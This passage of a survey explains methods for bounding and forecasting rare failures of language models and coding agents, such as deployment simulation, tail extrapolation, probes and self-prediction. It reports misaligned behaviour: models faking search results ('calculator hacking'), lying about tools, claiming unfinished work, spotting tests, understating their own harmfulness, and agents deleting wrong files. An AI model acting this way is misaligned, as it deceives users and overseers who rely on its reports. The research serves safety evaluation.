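Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Under the rule of three, a bound of 10% takes only 30 clean sessions, but these sessions kept producing new failures. The method can work with an unreliable grader if people check some of its labels. In one version, that cut the number of accurate labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

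The test sessions may differ from real use, as long as the developers know by how much. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one session to the next. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that fixing a fault found in testing can introduce a new one. A certificate for the old agent would not cover the new fault.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that take several steps. It reanalyses a 2024 evaluation that split a task into four milestones and started the agent ten times at each one. All 40 runs failed. From these results, the paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. The limit is at least 169 attempts if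 every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

An agent that starts over after each failure must pass all four milestones in a row. If it passes each milestone with a small probability $p$, its chance of finishing within $B$ attempts is about $Bp^4$. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, so its chance is about $(Bp)^4/24$, which grows much faster with $B$.

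Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The 40 runs don't test this assumption. An agent that learns from its failures would violate it, and so would a shared cause of success across milestones. Suppose that every attempt succeeds in 1% of campaigns and none does in the rest. Each of two milestones then has a 1% pass rate, and the chance of passing both is also 1%. If the milestones were independent, it would be one in 10,000.

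In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator decide what failure probability is acceptable and for which inputs, and that a statistical test determine whether the system meets that standard. Engineers then don't have to judge how much harm is acceptable, and the certificate has a definite pass or fail. Levy and Perl's own test is less convincing for language models. It makes small random changes to an input, records the system's confidence in its best wrong answer, and fits a normal curve to the results to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. They acknowledge that the curve doesn't always fit and that the test leaves out deliberate attacks. They follow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, but a fitted curve can reach such a figure only by extrapolating to rates that nobody has observed in tests.

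### What the bound means for one session

Suppose the company meets every condition and records 30,000 clean sessions. The programmer now has good evidence that the average risk is below one in 10,000, but she has learned nothing more about her own session. Running many sessions once each can't show whether an agent is like Model A or Model B. This would still be true after three million clean sessions, though the bound would fall to one in a million.

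The rule of three can give the programmer an upper bound on $p(x)$ if all the trials are runs of her session. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind for a single fixed prompt. It also searches for harmful outputs and adds up their exact probabilities. The total is only a lower bound on the risk, so the prompt may still be dangerous if the search finds nothing. To get an upper bound, the programmer would have to run her session many times on copies of her folder. She would need 299 runs without a failure for a bound of 1%, and about 30,000 for a bound of one in 10,000. Her next request would require a new set of runs.

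## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur after release

Developers who can't run enough tests to observe a rare failure may still be able to forecast how common it will be. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described why such forecasts are hard. A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so a developer can estimate the loss before training starts. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for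 a season. The failure rates in a safety case fall between these extremes of predictability, because each concerns a narrow kind of behaviour but averages it over many conversations.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Because people use language models so much, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also expect rare events that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such events from queries that have not failed yet. Most tests count a query as a pass if the model refuses it once. But a query that the model refuses 99 times in 100 is closer to failure than one it refuses 999,999 times in a million, and the method makes use of that difference. It has four steps:

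1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Turn each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ but spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment, and turn the resulting scores back into probabilities.

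Write $S(\psi)$ for the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries is $e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least $e^{-8}$, and the top 0.1% have at least $e^{-4}$. As the share became ten times smaller, $-\ln p$ halved from 8 to 4. On a straight line it will halve again with every further factor of ten:

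| Share of queries | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 8 | 0.03% | test |
| Top 0.1% | 4 | 1.8% | test |
| Top 0.01% | 2 | 14% | forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 1 | 37% | forecast |

If the testers had run each of their 1,000 queries once, they would most likely have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will fail more than a third of the time.

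The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows. One of these, the Gumbel, gives the straight line. Jones and colleagues expected the line partly by analogy with the smooth fall of loss during training. No theorem guarantees that a language model's scores follow it, so it has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

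They had another model write a large number of requests for dangerous information and tested the method on these. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

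The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points.

In most of these experiments, the "behaviour" was one exact sentence, because computing a model's probability of producing a given sentence takes only one pass. Real answers can convey the same information in many wordings, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a word that indicated the behaviour. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

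They also tried a setting without attackers, in which they had a language model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. They then gave the same model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about matters such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the normal curve. The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Their error was then 14 points, compared with 18 for the normal curve.

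### Measuring small probabilities

The first step can be expensive. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, a tester who samples 500 answers will usually see no failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of samples with importance sampling. The testers alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

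$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P'(y_i \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{B(y_i) = 1\}$$

Each answer from the altered copy is weighted by $P/P'$, where $P$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer and $P'$ is the copy's. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and its estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

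Such small probabilities are common. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered copy. They regularly shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely, based on the model's internal activity, to end in the rare event. Both methods deliberately produce many failures. That does little harm when the failure is text that only researchers read, but an agent with real tools could do damage during the test.

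### Kinds of query that are missing from the tests

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that people find new uses for it. Their deployments were also at most about 1,000 times as large as their tests, while a popular model receives billions of queries.

Even a random sample can miss a rare kind of prompt that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of them, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. Extending a line fitted to the test results would give too low a forecast, because the line would describe only the common kinds of prompt.

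Model B, the imaginary coding agent that fails only when a folder contains a file named "~", is an extreme case. Its elicitation probability is exactly zero in every folder without that file, so a tester whose sample includes no such file finds no near misses and has no trend to extrapolate. The method works only if the common queries include some that resemble the dangerous ones but are less likely to elicit the failure.

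Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was lower than the highest score found later. In one of the worse examples, the forecast used 250 prompts to predict the highest score among 2,050 others and was too low by a factor of about 60.

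In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, about one forecast in three was too low. The source of the queries may explain some of the difference. Jones and colleagues had a model write all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, so the queries probably resembled one another more than real users' messages do. A safety case that relies on the method should therefore show that the method works on real queries to the model in question.

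A forecaster can't learn about rare queries from common ones if the two share nothing, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. To keep the model from becoming more predictable by getting worse, they allow only adjustments that would lower a risk score. In a game in which a model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut it by a factor of 3.3. The training set still has to include the rare kinds of input, so someone has to know what they are or collect enough data to capture them.

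### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI forecasts failure rates from what its users have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
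2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, in this case an AI model with written instructions, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The fifth step is rare in AI safety testing, where developers often publish a score without later checking it against what happened after release. This check only shows whether the forecast predicts the grader's verdicts, so it can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If a grader misses a certain kind of failure before release, it will miss it again afterwards, and the forecast will still look accurate.

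Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concerned misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business customers, the company's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file.

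### What the simulation predicted correctly

OpenAI's older tests use prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are good at provoking failures, but a model's score on them does not translate directly into a rate. Williams and colleagues compared the older tests with the simulation on nine of the harmful-content categories across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the older tests in seven. Three of the older tests' six mistakes concerned extremist content, where they had found no failures in any of the models and so could not detect a change. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the older tests nine.

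The forecast rates were usually close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Across 60 category-release pairs, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others, and any forecaster who knows roughly which kinds are common will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation between the simulation's forecasts and the outcomes is about 0.88. Using the rates from the previous release, GPT-5.2, as the forecasts gives a correlation of about 0.87.

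The simulation can also reveal new kinds of failure. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. Because this behaviour was fairly common, the finding is little evidence that the search would catch rarer ones. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about three in 100,000 replies, and their search of real conversations found none. The predicted limit assumes that the search catches every kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

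### What it got wrong

The researchers had also predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than somebody who assumed that nothing had changed since the last release. It did not. Their score measured how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no support for an advantage (p = 0.66). With only 20 categories and a few large errors dominating the average, the test might have missed a modest advantage. Here are some of the forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000:

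| Behaviour | Last release | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The simulation suggested that the behaviour had nearly disappeared, but it had tripled. The best result was for lying about tools, where the simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise that nobody could have inferred from the last release.

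Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation does better where it matters, in categories whose rates change substantially. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change, and so must decide whether to believe a forecast that differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rates of five categories would more than double or fall by more than half. Three moved in the predicted direction, but calculator hacking and fabricated facts moved the opposite way. Five cases are too few to show how far to trust a forecast of a large change, but they give some reason for caution in both directions.

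To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. This ruled out changes in what users ask, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation itself. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that serves users, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be more accurate, and repeating the comparison after each release will show whether they are.

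Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The first set also did no better than the old rates (p = 0.64).

A forecast can also be wrong because people change what they ask. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks. A new tool or a major news event could bring conversations unlike any in the sample. This problem is larger for people outside OpenAI, who cannot see its users' conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of OpenAI's, the average error grew from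 a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Signs of a test, and very rare failures

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own replies came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For older kinds of test, the figure was 98.9% to 100%, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of replies in one set of tests for scheming.

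These figures are averages over mostly ordinary conversations. A model might still become suspicious in the few that allow serious misbehaviour, since an unusual opportunity to do harm can look like a test. The similar averages are good evidence for forecasts of everyday failures, but weaker evidence for forecasts of rare and severe ones.

The method cannot forecast very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the lower limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and still uses red-teaming for rarer risks. A claim that a coding agent deletes the wrong files in at most one session in 10,000 would fall within that limit, but the cap on catastrophes in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is hundreds of millions of times lower.

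### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent's sessions are harder to replay than a chatbot's, because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. The original files may have changed since the session, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

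They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent, Codex. A third model was given a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. With all the extra material for the tool simulator, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. When the researchers replayed sessions with the model that had originally run them, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in the real sessions.

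This is encouraging for a company that wants to forecast unwanted deletions. It would still need to check the deletions themselves, because a simulated folder can look realistic to a judge but lack the oddly named file or symbolic link that makes the real agent delete something it shouldn't.

### Forecasts before training

A developer could prevent some failures by forecasting how training data will change a model. Data that looks harmless can have surprising effects. For example, a model trained on lists of numbers may come to prefer pandas if the model that wrote the lists was told to love pandas. Neither people nor AI judges can detect this preference by reading the lists.

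Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, looked for it in the model's internal activity. They ran the untrained-on data through the model, averaged the activity it produced, and added a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions such as "What is your favourite animal?". The share of answers that named the panda was their forecast of what training would do. It took about a fifth of the computing time of actual training. The results for one model, Qwen3-14B, were mixed:

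| Preferred answer | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but misses almost all of the effect, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result instead of choosing one beforehand.

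They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. The rate before training was 40.75%. The method correctly forecast a rise for all four, but its highest forecast, 52.1%, was for a dataset that raised the rate only to 44.85%. So far the method may help a developer decide which data to examine more closely, but a safety case could not rely on the rates it forecasts.

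### Which conversation will go wrong

None of these forecasts identifies the conversations that will go wrong. The simulation's forecast for violent wrongdoing was correct to the first decimal place, at 15.9 replies per 100,000, but OpenAI could not use it to tell which replies those would be. Likewise, a forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will succeed 37% of the time does not specify that query.

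Jones and colleagues' method contains some instance-level information, because it starts from the elicitation probability of each test query. Anyone with those probabilities can average them to get a failure rate, or combine them to get the aggregate risk. They can also read the riskiest queries and look for a shared feature that might serve as a warning sign in new ones.

Deployment simulation produces one reply to each opening, so it yields a rate but no estimate of $p(x)$ for any single conversation. A small change would connect the two levels. If the new model wrote two independent replies to each opening, the share of openings in which both replies failed would estimate the average of $p(x)^2$, and

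$$\mathrm{Var}(p(x)) = \mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] - r^2$$

Knowledge of individual situations can reduce the Brier score by at most this variance. With a failure rate of 1%, both replies would fail in one in 10,000 openings if the model were like Model A, and in one in 100 if it were like Model B. The company would then know whether a predictor that works on single inputs was worth looking for, though it would still have to find one.

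The programmer cannot assume that a query is as likely to produce a harmful answer as a similar query that somebody has already tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when nobody designed the new wording to get past the model's refusals.

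## Predicting what a model will do with a given input

A programmer who wants a forecast for her own session needs one that depends on her folder and her request. Researchers have tried to get such forecasts from a model's past results, its own statements, its internal activity and repeated runs. The methods differ in when the forecast arrives and in what it costs:

| Method | What it estimates | When | Main cost |
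|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Chance that the result will be acceptable | Before the model sees the input | Thousands of scored past results |
| Stated confidence or self-prediction | Chance that an answer is right, or how the model would behave | Before the answer or along with it | A short extra question |
| Internal signals | Chance that the answer will be right | After the model reads the input, before it writes | Access to the model's internals, plus scored examples |
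| Behaviour forecaster | How the model would behave on further runs | After one complete run | Many runs for training, then very little |
| Repeated runs | The elicitation probability $p(x)$ | After several complete runs | A full run for each repetition |

The programmer could act on any of the first three before the agent touches her files. The last two need complete runs, which she would have to do on a copy of her folder.

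### Assessors and the accuracy-rejection curve

*PredictaBoard* tests assessors that see only the text of a question. Each one turns the text into a list of numbers and passes them to a standard classifier, which has learned from questions that the model has already answered. The benchmark scores the assessor and the model as a pair, with an accuracy-rejection curve:

1. The assessor forecasts the model's chance of success on each new question.
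2. The testers rank the questions from the highest forecast to the lowest.
3. They reject every question below some threshold and calculate the model's accuracy on the rest.
4. They repeat this for every threshold and plot the accuracy against the share of questions rejected.

Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right, an accuracy of 70%. An assessor ranks the questions from the highest forecast chance of success to the lowest, and in that order the results are four right, one wrong, two right, one wrong, one right and one wrong. If the assessor rejects the bottom three questions, the model gets six of the other seven right, or 86%. If it rejects the bottom six, the model gets all four of the others right. A user who can tolerate 20% errors can keep seven questions, and one who can tolerate only 10% can keep four. The share of questions kept is the size of the operating envelope at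 that tolerance. An assessor that ranked the questions at random would leave the accuracy at about 70% however many it rejected.

The researchers paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors each, and trained the assessors on a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. They used AUROC to measure how well each assessor separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Most pairs scored close to 0.5, and the best about 0.7.

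The best pairs could keep a good share of questions at 80% accuracy, but the most accurate model already got 75% right without any rejections. The share fell sharply at 90% accuracy and was close to zero for every assessor above 95%. It was also smaller when the researchers tested the assessors on a different benchmark. An accuracy of 95% still allows one failure in 20, while the company with the coding agent wants at most one in 10,000.

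These were basic assessors and models from 2024 or earlier, so more advanced ones may do much better. But people had no obvious advantage. *PredictaBoard* cites a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people were only marginally better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right.

### Measuring what a task demands

An assessor that learns from the wording of questions may pick up patterns that hold in only one benchmark. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe each question by what it requires of whoever answers it, using 18 scales they wrote for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A question about where Sally will look for a marble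 that somebody moved while she was away may be at level 4 for understanding what other people believe and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. One small reasoning model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It solved 90.5% of a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 0 to 2 on those scales, and 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems that demand about 4 or 5.

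To forecast single results, they trained an assessor on the 18 demand levels and one further number, for how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with a fine-tuned language model that read the question itself and with an assessor that used a numerical summary of the words. The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives the full results. These are the average AUROC scores, with more weight on the more accurate models:

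| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row is the type-level forecast, which gives every question the same chance of success and so can't separate successes from failures. The demand levels separate them fairly well, and their advantage over the other assessors is largest on unfamiliar material. They also need little compute once a question has been rated. Training took four seconds per model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

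The forecasts were also well calibrated. The average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. But an AUROC of 0.75 means the assessor ranks a failure above a success about one time in four. AUROC fell further for models that reason at length before they answer. It dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which does not reason this way.

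The scales describe how difficult a task is, but an agent may delete the wrong files even on a task that is easy for it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues leave propensities to future work. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of their co-authors considers that extension especially promising for safety. The extension will need a different kind of scale if Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are right that a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little.

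### Asking the model

Using the model itself as the forecaster takes the fewest resources. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four models 316 prediction tasks from 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine and finance. The models had to give a probability for each row of a table without seeing any correct answers. Their probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a median gap between forecast and frequency of 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model's forecasts for a task were often all too high or all too low.

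The forecasts could still help a user decide which answers to discard, because a model was usually more accurate when its probability was close to 0 or 1. The AUROC for spotting a model's own errors varied by task, from about 0.4, which is worse than guessing, to almost 0.9. It was higher on tasks the model was already good at, so confidence was least informative where users most needed a warning. A model's rating of its own skill at a whole task was even less reliable.

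In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and compared the predictions with the rates measured in nine behavioural evaluations. The correlation was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test items. But it was 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The models seem to have drawn on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

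The errors were also biased, with models reporting less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. A safety case that relied on self-reports would therefore tend to understate the risk. Training a model on its own record taught it to make some narrow predictions, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect that asking a model what it would do in a described situation will predict its behaviour poorly. A model asked how it would respond to a described jailbreak has not received the jailbreak itself, which may change its behaviour. Likewise, asking an agent whether it would delete a file named "~" alerts it to the danger, but it would get no such warning if it came across the file in a folder.

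Self-reports are more useful for distinguishing models that behave very differently. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after further training. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness averaged 0.62 in one group and 0.36 in another, and correlated strongly with their scores in separate harmfulness assessments. This is evidence about a type-level property, and it does not help predict in which session a model will do harm. The models also differed in behaviour far more than two ordinary releases would.

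### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation $h_i$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_Dh_D$$

A high probe score $z$ predicts one outcome and a low $z$ the other. Researchers fit the probe's weights on inputs whose outcomes they know. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones, with 94% accuracy on clear-cut cases. A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations distinguish true statements from false ones.

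Probes can also predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model starts answering. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after each had read a question but before it produced its first token. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, and did better than the model's stated confidence and than assessors without access to the activations. The forecast takes little more computation than reading the question, but it requires access to the model's internals, so a programmer without that access would have to get it from the company.

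Probes predict a model's success less accurately when the model reasons at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested whether probes could predict if the most common of five answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B would be right. With the model set to reason at length, a linear probe scored an AUROC of only 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so the model held some information that the linear probe couldn't extract. But when the target was the model's success rate, the flexible probe's performance fell more than the linear probe's. A plausible explanation for the weaker predictions is that success depends partly on reasoning the model has not yet produced. If so, a coding agent should be even harder to predict at the start, because its later steps also depend on what its tools return.

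### Running the same input again

Repeated runs need no theory of what makes an input risky. If $k$ of $n$ runs show the behaviour, $k/n$ estimates $p(x)$, with a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(x)\,(1 - p(x))}{n}}$$

If the true probability of a behaviour is 30%, an estimate from ten runs will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 90% chance that the behaviour will not appear in any of the ten runs.

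Repeated runs on the same input can differ because of random sampling and server load, and an agent may also get a different reply from a website or a slow program. A claim about one input is therefore usually a claim about a probability, and "it will delete the file" is a reasonable forecast only when $p(x)$, the probability that the model deletes the file given input $x$, is close to 1.

This randomness limits how well any method can score, so a low score doesn't always mean that the assessor has missed a pattern. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of its inputs and 60% of the time on the other half. A forecaster who knows both figures and which half each input is in will have an AUROC of only 0.70. For Model A, the coding agent with the same 1% risk in every session, no forecaster can beat 0.5.

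Rabanser and colleagues regard sensitivity to wording, rounding differences and inconsistent results as signs of poor reliability, and they object that researchers usually treat these as separate oddities. Reliability does not automatically improve as models become more capable.

### Forecasting further runs from one run

Running every input ten times takes too much compute for everyday use. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) do the repeated runs only during training. They run a reasoning model many times, record what it does, and train a second model, which they call a behaviour forecaster, to predict the result from the prompt, reasoning and answer of a single run.

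They chose two targets. The first is the probability that the model will give the same answer if it runs again. They ran the model ten times on each prompt and calculated, for each run, the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. The second target is how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. They removed one part at a time, ran the model ten times on each shortened prompt, and measured how much less often the original answer appeared. For this target they kept only answers that appeared in at least 70% of the original runs, because otherwise ordinary variation between runs could have looked like an effect of the removed text.

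The main model was OLMo-3-7B-Think and the second was Qwen3.5-2B, both small. The prompts were mathematical word problems, factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and artificial logic puzzles, although Qwen's runs on the word problems were too long to include. Each forecaster started as a copy of the model whose behaviour it had to predict. Levy and colleagues compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning and gave their own forecasts. These are the rank correlations between forecasts and results for Qwen, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering:

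| Forecaster | Repeating the answer | Effect of removed text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

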